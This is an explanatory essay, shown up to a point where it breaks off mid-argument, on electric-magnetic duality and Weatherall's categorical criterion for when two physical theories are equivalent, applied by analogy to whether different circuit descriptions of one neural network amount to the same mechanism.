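# Electric-magnetic duality, theoretical equivalence, and when two descriptions of one neural network say the same thing

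## Background: one question about fields and networks

Electric-magnetic duality is a symmetry of Maxwell's equations, the laws of electricity and magnetism, in empty space. If a pair of electric and magnetic fields satisfies the equations, they are still satisfied when the magnetic field replaces the electric field and the electric field, with its sign reversed, replaces the magnetic field. Physicists call this swap a duality, and they use the same word for many deeper correspondences in quantum field theory and string theory. They often treat two dual theories as one theory in two forms. *Equivalence and Duality in Electromagnetism* (Weatherall 2019) quotes the philosopher Dean Rickles, for whom theories are dual, roughly, when "they determine the same physics".

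A similar claim appears in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal workings produce its behaviour. Suppose two research teams study how one trained language model completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". Each team lists some of the model's internal parts and explains how they produce the answer. The two lists have little in common, but they account for the answers equally well. Someone then remarks that the teams have found the same mechanism and have only described it differently. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) make a claim of this kind in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, where they conclude that structurally different circuits inside one model "implement the same computation".

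What would have to be true for two descriptions that look different to mean the same thing?

### Fields and test charges

A field is a quantity that has a value at every point in space. The Feynman Lectures on Physics give temperature as an example. It is a single number at each point in a room, and it may change over time. An electric field has a strength and a direction, so people picture it as an arrow at every point. They picture a magnetic field as a second set of arrows.

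The arrows matter because of what they do to charged matter. A particle with charge q, moving with velocity v, feels the force

F = q(E + v × B),

where E is the electric field at the particle's position, B is the magnetic field there, and v × B is an arrow at right angles to both v and B. The electric part of the force acts along the electric field whether the particle moves or not. The magnetic part, as the University of Texas' *Lorentz Force Law* explains, acts at right angles to the motion and vanishes for a particle at rest. It can bend a particle's path but can never speed the particle up or slow it down.

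A physicist can find out what field fills a region by putting a charged particle, called a test charge, there and watching it. Michigan State University's *Electric Charge and Electric Field* defines the electric field as the force per unit of charge, and assumes the test charge is too small to disturb the field being measured. A test charge released from rest starts to move in a purely electric field but stays at rest in a purely magnetic one. The swap turns a purely electric field into a purely magnetic one, which is why Weatherall denies that a field and its dual are equivalent.

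However, the equations for empty space contain no charges. They relate the fields at one place and moment to the fields nearby and just afterwards. A separate force law connects the fields to anything a person could observe. We can call such a connection a *reading*, meaning a rule that assigns predictions to the symbols of a theory. Much of the argument about duality concerns whether the reading should stay fixed when we swap the electric and magnetic fields.

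### Agreeing on what anyone can see

One weather report gives the temperature as 20 degrees Celsius and another as 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The numbers differ, but either report can be converted into the other without losing anything. Two theories related in this way are *theoretically equivalent*. *Dualities in Physics* (De Haro and Cinti, 2025) gives the usual short explanation, that the two "say the same thing, in different words".

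Suppose a wall clock is sealed so that only its dial is visible. One person thinks a wound spring drives the hands, and another thinks a battery does. They agree about where the hands will point at every moment, so their accounts are *empirically equivalent*, meaning that they agree on everything observable. But the accounts differ in meaning, since they describe different mechanisms and at most one of them is true.

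The accounts in this example make the same observable predictions only while the case is sealed, so whether they are empirically equivalent depends on what counts as observable. It also depends on how the accounts are interpreted. In the weather reports, we can't get a prediction from "20" without knowing the scale. If one report uses Celsius and the other Fahrenheit, they contradict each other when both print "20" and agree when the first prints "20" and the second "68".

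Philosophers disagree about whether theories that agree on all observations also have the same content. In the review *Theoretical Equivalence in Physics*, Weatherall (2018) reports that they often take empirical equivalence to be necessary for theoretical equivalence, and sometimes take it to be sufficient. Someone who thinks it is sufficient has to accept that if nobody could ever open the clock's case, the spring account and the battery account would have the same content. Many people find that hard to believe, but others reply that a difference that could never show up anywhere is not a difference.

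The dispute is much older than string theory. *Theoretical Equivalence and Duality* (2019) traces it through the logical positivists to Henri Poincaré, who held that the choice of a geometry for physical space is a convention, and to the letters between Leibniz and Samuel Clarke. Clarke defended Newton in those letters, and Leibniz denied that moving the entire material world to another place would make a different world. De Haro and Cinti report general agreement that a duality does not by itself settle whether two theories are equivalent. Most philosophers want both a formal match between the theories and an argument about what the theories mean.

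### What there is to describe in a network

A neural network is a long calculation. Its *weights*, also called parameters, are numbers set during training that then stay the same for every input. Its *activations* are the intermediate results between an input and its output, so they change with each input. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) suggests thinking of the weights as implementing algorithms that transform the activations step by step.

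Most language models are transformers, which are built from a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which mainly carry information from one position in the text to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately. The attention heads and MLPs all read from a shared running total, the residual stream, and add their results back into it.

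A researcher who has the model can inspect all of its numbers, but there are billions of them, which makes the network difficult to understand. A *mechanistic description* is an account of which parts of the network produce a behaviour and what each part computes.

A single neuron, one number among the activations, is often a poor unit for such an account because it may respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Researchers therefore look for *features*. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that researchers take to stand for something, such as the colour blue or a refusal to answer. A direction is a mixture of neurons in fixed proportions, and the feature is active to the extent that the current activations contain that mixture.

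A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that researchers train to find such directions. It usually learns several times as many directions as there are neurons, and rebuilds each set of activations as a sum of only a few of them. In symbols, h ≈ Dz, where h holds the activations, the columns of D are the directions, and z holds the amount of each direction, with nearly all entries zero. Training penalises poor reconstruction and the use of many directions at once. A person or an automated system proposes a label for a direction only after training, by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

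A *circuit* is a subset of a network's parts and connections that, according to the researchers who propose it, produces a behaviour. The network's whole calculation can be drawn as a diagram, with a dot for each part and an arrow wherever one part's output feeds into another. The circuit is what remains after erasing everything the behaviour doesn't seem to need. For sentences like the one about John and Mary, a well-known circuit consists of interacting attention heads. The dots can also be features, which describe what the activations represent. The circuit then depends on the choices made in finding those features.

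Researchers check descriptions like these with *interventions*, in which they set, swap or delete an internal value and observe the output. In a common version, activation patching, a researcher runs the model on the original sentence and on an altered one, perhaps with other names, and stores the activations. The researcher then repeats one of these runs with a single activation copied in from the other. If the answer changes, the copied activation affected it.

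An intervention on a network works roughly like a test charge in a field, in that it turns a claim about something internal into a prediction that can fail. But a good test charge doesn't disturb the field, whereas an intervention disturbs the network on purpose, and other parts of the network may respond. Even a clean effect shows only that a part matters, not what it computes. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point out that the same effect can fit different accounts of what the part does.

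### Two literatures arrive at the question

James Weatherall, a philosopher of science at the University of California, Irvine, released *Equivalence and Duality in Electromagnetism* as a preprint in 2019 and later published it in *Philosophy of Science*. Philosophers had already written a good deal about both dualities and when two theories are equivalent, but the two discussions had very little contact. Weatherall connected them using electromagnetism, the simplest example available. He could do this more easily with electromagnetism than with string theory because the relation between its symbols and the world is much clearer.

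Weatherall concludes that either dual theories are not in general equivalent or philosophers have been using the wrong notion of empirical equivalence, and finds the first option more attractive. De Haro (2020), in *On Empirical Equivalence and Duality*, argues instead that, on a judicious reading of existing criteria, dual theories can count as empirically equivalent even when they look very different.

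Interpretability researchers had grown used to speaking of "the" circuit for a task, as if there could be only one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the field's standards guarantee a unique explanation of a given behaviour. They used classical mechanics to explain what it would mean if the standards did not. Its Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations, by their account, posit different underlying entities but yield identical predictions.

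They present that case as an example of underdetermination, the worry that the evidence may not be enough to decide between competing theories. Underdetermined theories are rivals, like the spring and the battery, and at most one of them is true, whereas equivalent theories are no more rivals than Celsius and Fahrenheit are. Knowing that two descriptions of a network fit the same evidence doesn't tell us whether they are rivals or equivalent.

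Researchers who study networks have not agreed on an answer, or even on the terms for discussing it. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. By that standard, the structurally different circuits that Makou and colleagues describe as one computation would be conflicting explanations. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) identify and reject a largely unspoken assumption in the field, that each task has a unique or nearly unique mechanism inside the model. They call the alternatives both "functionally equivalent mechanisms" and "competing mechanisms". Both labels could fit if "equivalent" means only that the circuits perform the task equally well, but it is hard to see how the circuits could compete if it means that they amount to the same explanation of how the model works.

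Related questions arise when comparing separate networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) studies networks that add numbers the way a clock face adds hours. Earlier work had sorted these networks into two kinds, nicknamed "clock" and "pizza". The 2025 paper attributes the same abstract algorithm to both, though they differ in detail. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask more generally when two models share an interpretation, and observe that the field has no precise notion of a valid interpretation.

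### What people do with a single description

Sharkey and colleagues list several practical aims for interpretability, including monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition, changing their internal mechanisms, and predicting their behavior in untested situations. Each aim requires a description of the network, and a team will usually work from the one its chosen method produced.

A developer might try to remove a behaviour by deleting the connections in the circuit responsible for it. If a second circuit with few parts in common also supports the behaviour, the edit may not remove it. Similarly, an auditor might argue that a model ignores an applicant's nationality because no part of the circuit for the decision carries that information. That argument may fail if another circuit, which does no worse on any of the auditor's tests, has a part that carries it. Barez and colleagues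 caution that finding a direction which steers a model towards or away from refusing a request does not show that this direction is the only way, or the whole way, the model represents refusal. A monitor that watches only that direction could therefore miss others.

The developer and the auditor both assume, probably without saying so, that a different but equally good description would have led them to the same decision. This is a safe assumption if the descriptions differ only as Celsius and Fahrenheit do, but much less safe if all they have in common is a good score on the same test sentences.

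Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view on which an explanation need not be unique as long as it supports prediction or control. That seems right for a limited job, such as correcting an error on known inputs, but safety work often requires more. Barez and colleagues say that mechanistic methods are most needed for, among other things, guarantees that hold beyond the inputs tested and evidence that a model lacks some capability, because behavioural tests can confirm only that a capability is present. Two descriptions may match on every input tried so far and still differ on whether the model has the capability.

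## When two theories count as equivalent

### Translating one vocabulary into another

A mathematician can describe the ordering of the numbers with either <, "less than", or ≤, "less than or equal to". Both symbols can express the same facts, because each can be defined in terms of the other: x ≤ y means that x < y or x = y, and x < y means that x ≤ y and x ≠ y. Logicians call two theories *definitionally equivalent* when each can define all the terms of the other and, once these definitions are added, both theories imply the same statements.

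The exact version concerns theories in first-order logic, the standard formal language of "for all", "there is", "and" and "not". Such a theory has a vocabulary and a set of axioms. An explicit definition of a new term p is a sentence of the form ∀x (p(x) ↔ φ(x)), where φ uses only the old vocabulary. Two theories are definitionally equivalent if each can be extended with definitions of all the other's terms so that the two extended theories have exactly the same consequences. *Morita Equivalence* (Barrett and Halvorson, 2015) explains that these definitions add words but no claims, in the sense that any sentence using the new words has an equivalent without them.

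The philosopher Clark Glymour brought this idea to physics in the 1970s, when W. V. Quine was making a similar proposal. According to Weatherall's review, both wanted to allow for theories that are empirically but not theoretically equivalent.

Lawrence Sklar pointed out in 1982 that definitional equivalence relates symbols to symbols, but a physical theory is also about something. Weatherall illustrates this with the mathematics of Brownian motion, which describes a grain of pollen jittering in a fluid and also, on some accounts, the price of a share. Replacing "position" with "price" translates the pollen theory perfectly into the share theory, but nobody would call them the same theory. To show that two theories are equivalent, a dictionary must therefore preserve theorems and also translate each claim into one with the same observable consequences.

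### Many potentials, one field

Physicists rarely write their theories in first-order logic, so Glymour worked with solutions instead of sentences. Weatherall (2014) reconstructs his criterion in *Are Newtonian Gravitation and Geometrized Newtonian Gravitation Theoretically Equivalent?*. Under this criterion, two theories are equivalent if every solution of one has a unique partner among the solutions of the other, the partners have the same empirical content, and the geometrical objects in each partner are definable from those in the other.

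Weatherall tried this criterion on two formulations of electromagnetism that physicists use interchangeably. One of them describes the field with the *Faraday tensor*, F_ab, a single object that holds the electric and magnetic fields together. The other uses the *vector potential*, A_a, from which a physicist gets the field by differentiating:

F_ab = ∇_[a A_b].

The symbol ∇ stands for the rate of change from point to point, and the square brackets mean subtracting the same expression with a and b exchanged (up to a constant factor).

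Different potentials can give the same field. For example, the strength of a magnetic field along the z-axis is the rate at which A_y changes along x, minus the rate at which A_x changes along y. The potentials (0, Bx, 0) and (−By, 0, 0) both give a uniform field of strength B, because B − 0 = B and 0 − (−B) = B. In general, the field stays the same if we add to A_a any G_a for which ∇_[a G_b] = 0. Mathematicians call such a G_a *closed*, and physicists call the change to A_a a *gauge transformation*.

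So each potential determines a single field, but many potentials give the same field. Glymour's criterion requires uniqueness in both directions, so the two formulations are inequivalent by that standard. Glymour had reached the same verdict, for the same reason, about two versions of Newton's theory of gravity. In the familiar version, gravity is a force in flat spacetime. In the geometrized version, bodies follow the straightest available paths through a curved spacetime, with no gravitational force. Many gravitational potentials in the first version correspond to one curved geometry in the second.

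Weatherall rejects this verdict and denies that the potential describes something in the world that the field leaves out. On the standard interpretation, two potentials that differ by a gauge transformation can represent exactly the same physical situations, so the extra potentials do not represent extra possibilities. A criterion should therefore require a partner that is unique up to this physical equivalence.

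Gathering all the potentials for one field into a bundle and counting the bundle as the solution restores uniqueness. But Glymour also requires definability, and nobody has written down a "language of electromagnetism" in which to check the definitions. Weatherall therefore dropped definability and turned to category theory, a branch of mathematics that compares whole collections of structures through the maps between them. The logician Hans Halvorson had suggested that it would help with this question.

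### Solutions and arrows

A *category* consists of objects and arrows between them. An arrow f from A to B and an arrow g from B to C combine into an arrow g ∘ f from A to C. When three arrows follow one another, combining either adjacent pair first gives the same result: h ∘ (g ∘ f) = (h ∘ g) ∘ f. Every object A also has an identity arrow, 1_A, and combining it with another arrow leaves that arrow unchanged.

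A physical theory can be represented as a category whose objects are the theory's solutions. The arrows are maps that preserve the solutions' structure, such as a rotation that carries one field onto another. Two solutions are *isomorphic* if there are arrows between them in both directions that undo each other.

A *functor* is a translation between categories. It sends every object to an object and every arrow to an arrow, and it preserves identities and combinations, so F(1_A) = 1_F(A) and F(g ∘ f) = F(g) ∘ F(f).

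Two categories C and D are *equivalent* if there are functors F₁ from C to D and F₂ from D to C such that a round trip from any object ends at an object isomorphic to it. In symbols, F₂(F₁(A)) ≅ A for every A in C, and F₁(F₂(X)) ≅ X for every X in D. Following an arrow and then the isomorphism must also give the same result as following the isomorphism and then the round-trip version of the arrow.

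A small example shows what "up to isomorphism" allows. Suppose one category has a single object and its identity arrow, and another has two objects, P and Q, with their identity arrows, an arrow from P to Q, and its inverse. These categories are equivalent. One functor sends both P and Q to the single object, and another sends the single object to P. Applying the first and then the second takes Q to P, which is a different object but isomorphic to Q. Without the two arrows between P and Q, the same round trip would end at an object that is not isomorphic to Q, and no other choice of functors would make the categories equivalent.

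### Adding the predictions

Matching categories would not distinguish the pollen from the share price, so the criterion must also account for Sklar's point. Weatherall collects the possible predictions in W. For electromagnetism, an entry in W could list the paths of test bodies with various charge-to-mass ratios, along with the field's energy and momentum. Each theory has a reading, E₁ or E₂, which assigns an entry in W to every solution. (E₁ and E₂ are not electric fields.) W can pool the predictions of both theories, so it exists even if they agree on nothing.

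Theories T₁ and T₂ are equivalent, on this criterion, if there are functors F₁ from T₁ to T₂ and F₂ from T₂ to T₁ that satisfy two conditions:

1. *Matching*: F₁ and F₂ are inverse to each other up to isomorphism.
2. *Prediction*: E₂ ∘ F₁ = E₁ and E₁ ∘ F₂ = E₂.

The expression E₂ ∘ F₁ means "translate, then read". A physicist who reads a solution of T₁ directly must get the same predictions as one who translates it into T₂ and then applies T₂'s reading. Mathematicians say that such maps commute.

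The pollen and the share meet the matching criterion but not the prediction criterion. Two theories can also make the same predictions without matching. *On (Some) Gauge Theories of Gravity* (2025) discusses general relativity and a rival called the "teleparallel equivalent of general relativity", which has the same spacetime distances but a different rule for comparing directions at separate points. The obvious translation into general relativity replaces this rule with the standard one. It preserves all the predictions, because in both theories these depend only on the distances. But Weatherall and Helen Meskhidze showed that the translation is not an equivalence of categories, because something in the rival theory has no counterpart in general relativity.

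The same functors have to satisfy both conditions. Otherwise one could use one translation to prove that two theories match mathematically and another to prove that they agree on predictions, without noticing that the first pairs solutions with different observable consequences. Weatherall objects that the duality map pairs solutions in this way.

### Why fields and potentials pass

We can now apply the criterion to the two formulations of electromagnetism. Let the objects of T₁ be Faraday tensors on Minkowski spacetime, the flat spacetime of special relativity. An arrow from F_ab to F′_ab is an isometry χ that carries F_ab onto F′_ab. An isometry is a map, such as a shift or a rotation, that preserves all spacetime distances. Let the objects of T₂ be vector potentials.

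Suppose first that the arrows of T₂ are only those isometries that carry one potential exactly onto another. The zero potential and a constant non-zero potential both give a field of zero, but no isometry turns one into the other, so they are not isomorphic. A translation that preserves predictions must send both to the zero field, and translating back can recover only one of them. The two formulations are therefore not equivalent, just as they were not under Glymour's criterion.

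Weatherall's remedy is to add arrows for the gauge transformations. An arrow from A_a to A′_a becomes a pair (χ, G_a), where G_a is closed and

χ*(A′_a) = A_a + G_a.

Here χ* carries A′_a back along χ so that we can compare it with A_a. A_a becomes A′_a after a gauge transformation and a move. Let F₂ send each potential to its field and each pair (χ, G_a) to χ. To show that F₂ is half of an equivalence, we must check three things.

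- Every field comes from some potential. On Minkowski spacetime this follows from a classical theorem, Poincaré's lemma.
- F₂ never merges two arrows between the same potentials. If (χ, G_a) and (χ, G′_a) both run from A_a to A′_a, then G_a and G′_a both equal χ*(A′_a) − A_a, so they are the same.
- F₂ misses no arrow. If χ carries the field of A_a onto the field of A′_a, set G_a = χ*(A′_a) − A_a. Differentiating G_a gives the difference between two copies of one field, which is zero. So G_a is closed, and (χ, G_a) is an arrow that F₂ sends to χ.

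A functor that passes these checks always has a partner in the other direction. Here F₁ picks one potential for each field. Going from a field to a potential and back returns the same field. Going from a potential to its field and back may return a different potential, but a gauge arrow connects the two, just as an arrow connected P and Q.

The prediction condition follows from Weatherall's stipulation that the Faraday tensor exhausts the empirical content of both formulations. A potential therefore yields the same predictions as its field, so E₂ = E₁ ∘ F₂. The other half of the condition, E₂ ∘ F₁ = E₁, holds because mapping a field to a potential with F₁ and back with F₂ returns the same field.

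It is worth being clear about where the physics went in. The proof is short and not in dispute, but it starts from a stipulation about what counts as a prediction and a decision about which potentials to connect. The two are linked. Weatherall gives W no arrows except identities, so a reading, being a functor, has to assign the same predictions to any two solutions that an arrow connects. Whoever adds a gauge arrow between two potentials has already said that no observation in W tells them apart. (The same holds for a field and a rotated copy of it, so an entry in W has to describe a pattern of motion without regard to which way it faces.)

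The decision is harder for Newtonian gravity. Weatherall proves that the force version is equivalent to the geometrized one if and only if gauge arrows connect the gravitational potentials. Physicists have traditionally treated those potentials as distinct. Weatherall notes two reasons to connect them. No experiment could distinguish them, even in principle, and treating them as distinct leads to contradictions in a universe filled evenly with matter.

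### Is the test too easy to pass?

Euclidean geometry can be formulated using only points or using only lines. Definitional equivalence can't relate these two formulations because it provides no way to define a new kind of thing. Barrett and Halvorson study a looser relation that allows this, called Morita equivalence. They show that definitional equivalence implies Morita equivalence, which in turn implies categorical equivalence, and that neither converse holds. They conclude that definitional equivalence is too strict and categorical equivalence "too liberal", since we have good reason to distinguish some theories that are categorically equivalent.

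*Why Not Categorical Equivalence?* (Weatherall 2018) discusses an example that illustrates this complaint. The objects of one category are groups, the algebraic structures that mathematicians use to describe symmetry. A second category has giraffes as its objects, with arrows chosen to match the pattern of arrows between the groups. The two categories are equivalent by construction, even though giraffes are not groups.

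A defender can answer that the arrows carry more information than they seem to. In the category of sets, where the arrows are functions, a one-element set can be identified from the arrows alone, because there is exactly one arrow to it from every object. Each arrow from the one-element set to another set corresponds to one element of that other set. If the objects of some category matched this pattern, calling them giraffes would make no difference, because they would do everything that sets do.

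That answer works for sets, but Weatherall doubts that it works for physics. Many of the spacetimes allowed by general relativity have no symmetries, so in the usual category each has arrows only to itself and to exact copies of itself. Swapping two such spacetimes with different geometries, while leaving everything else alone, therefore doesn't change the pattern of arrows. The same problem arises with two simpler theories, one about a plane with two marked directions, north and east, and the other about a red bauble and a blue one. In each category there is exactly one arrow from any object to any other, so the categories are equivalent, even though a plane has infinitely many points and there are only two baubles.

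But not every swap of this sort is a defect. A ring is a system whose elements can be added and multiplied, and the order of multiplication may matter. In the opposite ring, A times B equals the original B times A. Replacing every ring with its opposite preserves all the arrows, although a ring and its opposite need not be isomorphic. Weatherall is inclined to see this as only a change of convention, like reading products from right to left. So it isn't always obvious whether a translation of a theory into itself treats different things as the same or only renames them.

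The prediction condition removes some of the bad cases but not all of them. It excludes a translation that swaps two universes with different geometries, because the swap changes the predictions. But suppose someone takes a physical theory T₁ and a category of giraffes with a matching pattern, and assigns each giraffe the predictions of its partner in T₁. Both conditions then hold. To exclude this case, one has to rule out interpretations chosen just to make the predictions match, or add a condition on the translation itself.

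Hudetz (2018), in *Definable categorical equivalence*, takes the second approach. A translation must send each solution to one that is definable from it, so the solutions' internal structure counts as well as the arrows between them. Weatherall thinks the proposal is promising but unfinished, because definability requires a language for each theory, which was the difficulty with Glymour's criterion. Meadows (2025), in *Found in Translation*, tries to use the language of mathematics as a whole. This risks counting too many theories as equivalent. Under one simple version, the theory of sets with one member and the theory of sets with two members are interdefinable, because the definitions can use irrelevant facts about how each set is built. Meadows designs a more careful framework to avoid such results.

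Others would include more objects in the categories. *Hume's dictum as a guide to ontology* (2024) observes that in practice the objects have always been configurations that obey a theory's equations, and suggests comparing kinematics as well as dynamics. March, in *On some examples from first-order logic as motivation for categorical equivalence of KPMs*, similarly extends the test to all the configurations a theory can describe, including those its equations forbid. Neil Dewar, on the other hand, argues in *On Internal Structure, Categorical Structure, and Representation* that one of Hudetz's counterexamples to categorical equivalence fails.

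Weatherall concedes that categorical equivalence is probably necessary for theoretical equivalence but not sufficient, while noting that nobody has produced a pair of actual physical theories that pass it and fail a stronger logical test. The concession matters little for duality. A test that is too weak passes some pairs that it should fail, but a translation that fails it would also fail a stronger test.

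### Which category, and which measurements?

Textbooks don't specify a category for a theory, so someone has to decide what the solutions are and which maps between them to allow. Whether two theories count as equivalent can depend on that decision, as it did with gravity.

Méloux and colleagues offered interpretability researchers the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics as an example of underdetermination, but whether the two are equivalent depends on how they are set up. Jill North had argued that the Hamiltonian formulation has less structure than the Lagrangian one, and Erik Curiel had argued the reverse. Thomas Barrett then proved, as Weatherall recounts, that the two are categorically equivalent when set up one way, but inequivalent when set up North's way or Curiel's. This showed that North and Curiel were disagreeing about what "Lagrangian mechanics" and "Hamiltonian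 mechanics" mean, though it didn't settle who was right about mechanics. *Nomic Structure and Reduction* (2026), which also treats theories as categories, holds that identifying dynamical equivalence requires physical or interpretative input.

We also have to decide which measurements to include in W. If the test matter is ordinary charged bodies, potentials that share a field are indistinguishable, and the two formulations of electromagnetism agree. But in the Aharonov–Bohm effect, a quantum particle travels through a region where the field is zero and the potential is not, and its behaviour is measurably different as a result. Weatherall concludes that any finding of equivalence is provisional, because later physics may supply a measurement that distinguishes the two theories. One could also cheat by leaving out of W every measurement on which the theories disagree. A claim that two theories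 are equivalent is therefore incomplete unless it states which measurements it covers.

Weatherall describes a more modest use of the criterion, which he credits to the philosopher Sarita Rosenstock, in which a category isn't expected to capture everything about a theory. Researchers start with a relation between two theories that already interests them, such as the map from a potential to its field, and ask whether it is a functor and which of the three checks it passes. A failed check shows what one theory has that the other lacks. This approach fits the cases where the criterion has been useful, but it relies mostly on a prior judgment that the theories agree empirically, which Weatherall admits is often murky.

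### What the symbols are about

Some philosophers think that no formal criterion could settle whether two theories are equivalent. According to Kevin Coffey, as described in Weatherall's review, two theories are equivalent when they represent the same things governed by the same laws, which depends on how we interpret them. This would explain why people who agree about all the theorems still disagree about gravity. James Nguyen likewise asks whether two theories license the same claims and inferences about the same target systems.

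In *On Dualities and Equivalences Between Physical Theories* (2018), Jeremy Butterfield argues that logical equivalence is too weak a standard for dual theories, because it can count two theories as equivalent when their interpretations contradict each other. For example, string theory has a duality between a space of radius R and a space of radius 1/R. The formulas correspond, but when R is large, one describes a large circle and the other a small one. De Haro and Cinti likewise count dual theories as equivalent only if they have the same domain of application, and De Haro's notion of physical equivalence in *Theoretical Equivalence and Duality* includes interpretation.

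Weatherall replies that Butterfield is right about dualities but wrong to treat the criterion as purely formal. The prediction condition is half of the criterion, and it is the half that dual theories fail. This seems a fair answer wherever the difference in interpretation affects what anyone could observe. It doesn't answer Coffey completely, because interpretations may differ without changing W.

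With gauge arrows in place, the force and geometrized versions of gravity satisfy both conditions, although solutions of the first have flat spacetime and solutions of the second generally have curved spacetime. Weatherall thinks one could probably still hold that spacetime is either flat or curved, so that at most one version is true. But he thinks this gets things backwards, because our best guide to the distinctions the world supports is the study of our best theories and the relations between them. Coffey could reply that taking theories as the guide in this way is itself an interpretation. The two conditions don't resolve that disagreement, but the case of a field and its dual doesn't depend on it, because they differ in how a charged particle moves.

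## What the swap of fields changes and what it leaves alone

### A quarter turn

In empty space, Maxwell's equations for the electric field E and the magnetic field B are

∇·E = 0,  ∇·B = 0,  ∇×E = −∂B/∂t,  ∇×B = (1/c²) ∂E/∂t,

where c is the speed of light. The divergence, ∇·, measures how much field flows out of a point, so in empty space no field lines begin or end. The curl, ∇×, measures how much the field circulates. A changing magnetic field therefore comes with a circulating electric field, and a changing electric field comes with a circulating magnetic field.

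The duality map D, in the form that De Haro and Cinti give it, replaces these fields with

E′ = cB,  B′ = −E/c.

The factors of c appear only because standard units measure the two fields on different scales. To check that the new fields solve the equations, we substitute them. The divergences are easy, since ∇·E′ = c∇·B = 0 and ∇·B′ = −(1/c)∇·E = 0. For the curls,

∇×E′ = c ∇×B = (1/c) ∂E/∂t = −∂B′/∂t,

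∇×B′ = −(1/c) ∇×E = (1/c) ∂B/∂t = (1/c²) ∂E′/∂t.

The map needs the minus sign because the two curl equations have opposite signs. Without it, the first of these lines would end in +∂B′/∂t, and the new fields would not be a solution.

Applying D twice gives −E and −B, which is the original field with every arrow reversed. Harvey, in *Magnetic Monopoles, Duality, and Supersymmetry*, identifies this with charge conjugation, the operation that reverses the sign of every charge. It takes four applications to get back to the start, so D behaves like a quarter turn. In fact it belongs to a continuous family of rotations,

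E′ = E cos θ + cB sin θ,  cB′ = cB cos θ − E sin θ,

all of which turn vacuum solutions into vacuum solutions. D is the case θ = 90°.

In terms of the Faraday tensor, the map is F ↦ ⋆F, where ⋆ is the Hodge star:

(⋆F)_ab = ½ ε_abcd F^cd.

The symbol ε_abcd is 1 or −1 when its four indices are all different, and 0 otherwise. F has six independent entries, one for each pair of the directions t, x, y and z. The three pairs that include time hold the electric field, and the other three hold the magnetic field. The star moves each entry to the pair made of the other two directions, sometimes changing its sign, so the tx and yz entries trade places. Maxwell's four equations become two, ∇_a F^ab = 0 and ∇_[a F_bc] = 0. The star exchanges these two equations, so if F satisfies both, ⋆F does too.

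### Why the solutions match

Weatherall puts this into the language of categories. The category EM consists of the Faraday tensors that satisfy the vacuum equations, with isometries as its arrows. D sends each F to ⋆F and leaves the isometries as they are. This makes D a functor, because moving a field and then taking its dual gives the same result as taking the dual and then moving it. (A mirror reflection reverses the sign of ⋆, so strictly the isometries have to preserve orientation.)

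D also passes the three checks that the translation from potentials to fields had to pass. Every field G is the dual of −⋆G, because applying the star twice reverses the sign. And since D doesn't alter the arrows, it can't merge two of them or miss any. D is therefore an equivalence of EM with itself, and the matching condition holds. The match is tighter than the one between potentials and fields, because undoing D returns exactly the original field.

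### One electron in two fields

If a physicist connects a ten-volt supply to two metal plates one centimetre apart in a vacuum, the electric field between the plates is nearly uniform, with a strength of 1000 volts per metre. D turns it into a magnetic field of strength 1000/(2.998 × 10⁸) ≈ 3.34 × 10⁻⁶ tesla, pointing the opposite way. That field is just as easy to produce, because a long coil with 100 turns per metre, carrying about 27 milliamperes, has such a field inside it.

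Now release an electron from rest in each. Between the plates it accelerates at

a = eE/m ≈ 1.76 × 10¹⁴ m/s²,

where e is the size of its charge and m is its mass. Within ten nanoseconds it has moved almost nine millimetres. Inside the coil it stays where it is.

A moving electron does feel the magnetic field. If it crosses the field at 10⁶ metres per second, the force evB always acts at right angles to its motion, so it travels in a circle at constant speed. Setting evB equal to mv²/r, the force that holds a particle in a circle of radius r, gives

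r = mv/(eB) ≈ 1.7 m.

An electron that starts across the electric field at the same speed follows a parabola and speeds up. After it travels one centimetre forward, the electric field has pushed it nearly nine millimetres sideways. The magnetic field would have pushed it about 0.03 millimetres, less by a factor of c/v, or about 300.

The energy stored in the two fields is the same. The energy density is

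u = ½ε₀(E² + c²B²),

where ε₀ is the electric constant. D only exchanges the two terms in the bracket. In both cases u is about 4.4 × 10⁻⁶ joules per cubic metre.

The Poynting vector, (1/μ₀) E × B, gives the flow of energy, where μ₀ is the magnetic constant. It doesn't change either, since E′ × B′ = cB × (−E/c) = E × B. The stress-energy tensor collects the energy density, the flow of energy and momentum, and the pressures and tensions in the field. These pressures and tensions depend on sums such as E_xE_y + c²B_xB_y. D swaps the two terms and leaves the sum unchanged, so it preserves the whole tensor.

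| Quantity | Original field | Dual field |
|---|---|---|
| Energy density | 4.4 × 10⁻⁶ J/m³ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁶ J/m³ |
| Poynting vector | 0 | 0 |
| Tension along the field lines | 4.4 × 10⁻⁶ N/m² | 4.4 × 10⁻⁶ N/m² |
| E² − c²B² | +10⁶ (V/m)² | −10⁶ (V/m)² |
| Acceleration of an electron at rest | 1.76 × 10¹⁴ m/s² | 0 |
| Path of an electron crossing at 10⁶ m/s | parabola | circle of radius 1.7 m |

In a footnote, Weatherall finds it hard to see any claims that the duality preserves. That seems too strong, because Weatherall's own list of what W contains includes the energy-momentum (or stress-energy) tensor, which the duality preserves.

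Half of E² − c²B², in suitable units, is the standard Lagrangian of the free field, the expression from which physicists derive its equations and conserved quantities. D reverses the sign of this Lagrangian without changing the field equations. But Bliokh, Bekshaev and Nori (2012), in *Dual electromagnetism*, show that some quantities derived from it are not symmetric between the two fields, including the usual formula for the spin of light, the part of its angular momentum that comes from polarisation. They propose another Lagrangian that restores the symmetry and gives the same field equations. D preserves the total flow of energy and momentum, but whether it preserves the division of angular momentum into spin and orbital parts depends on which formula one adopts.

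### Weatherall's argument, premise by premise

Weatherall's argument needs very little beyond the electron. In what follows, E without further comment is the reading and not the electric field.

1. The predictions in W include the paths of electrically charged test particles.
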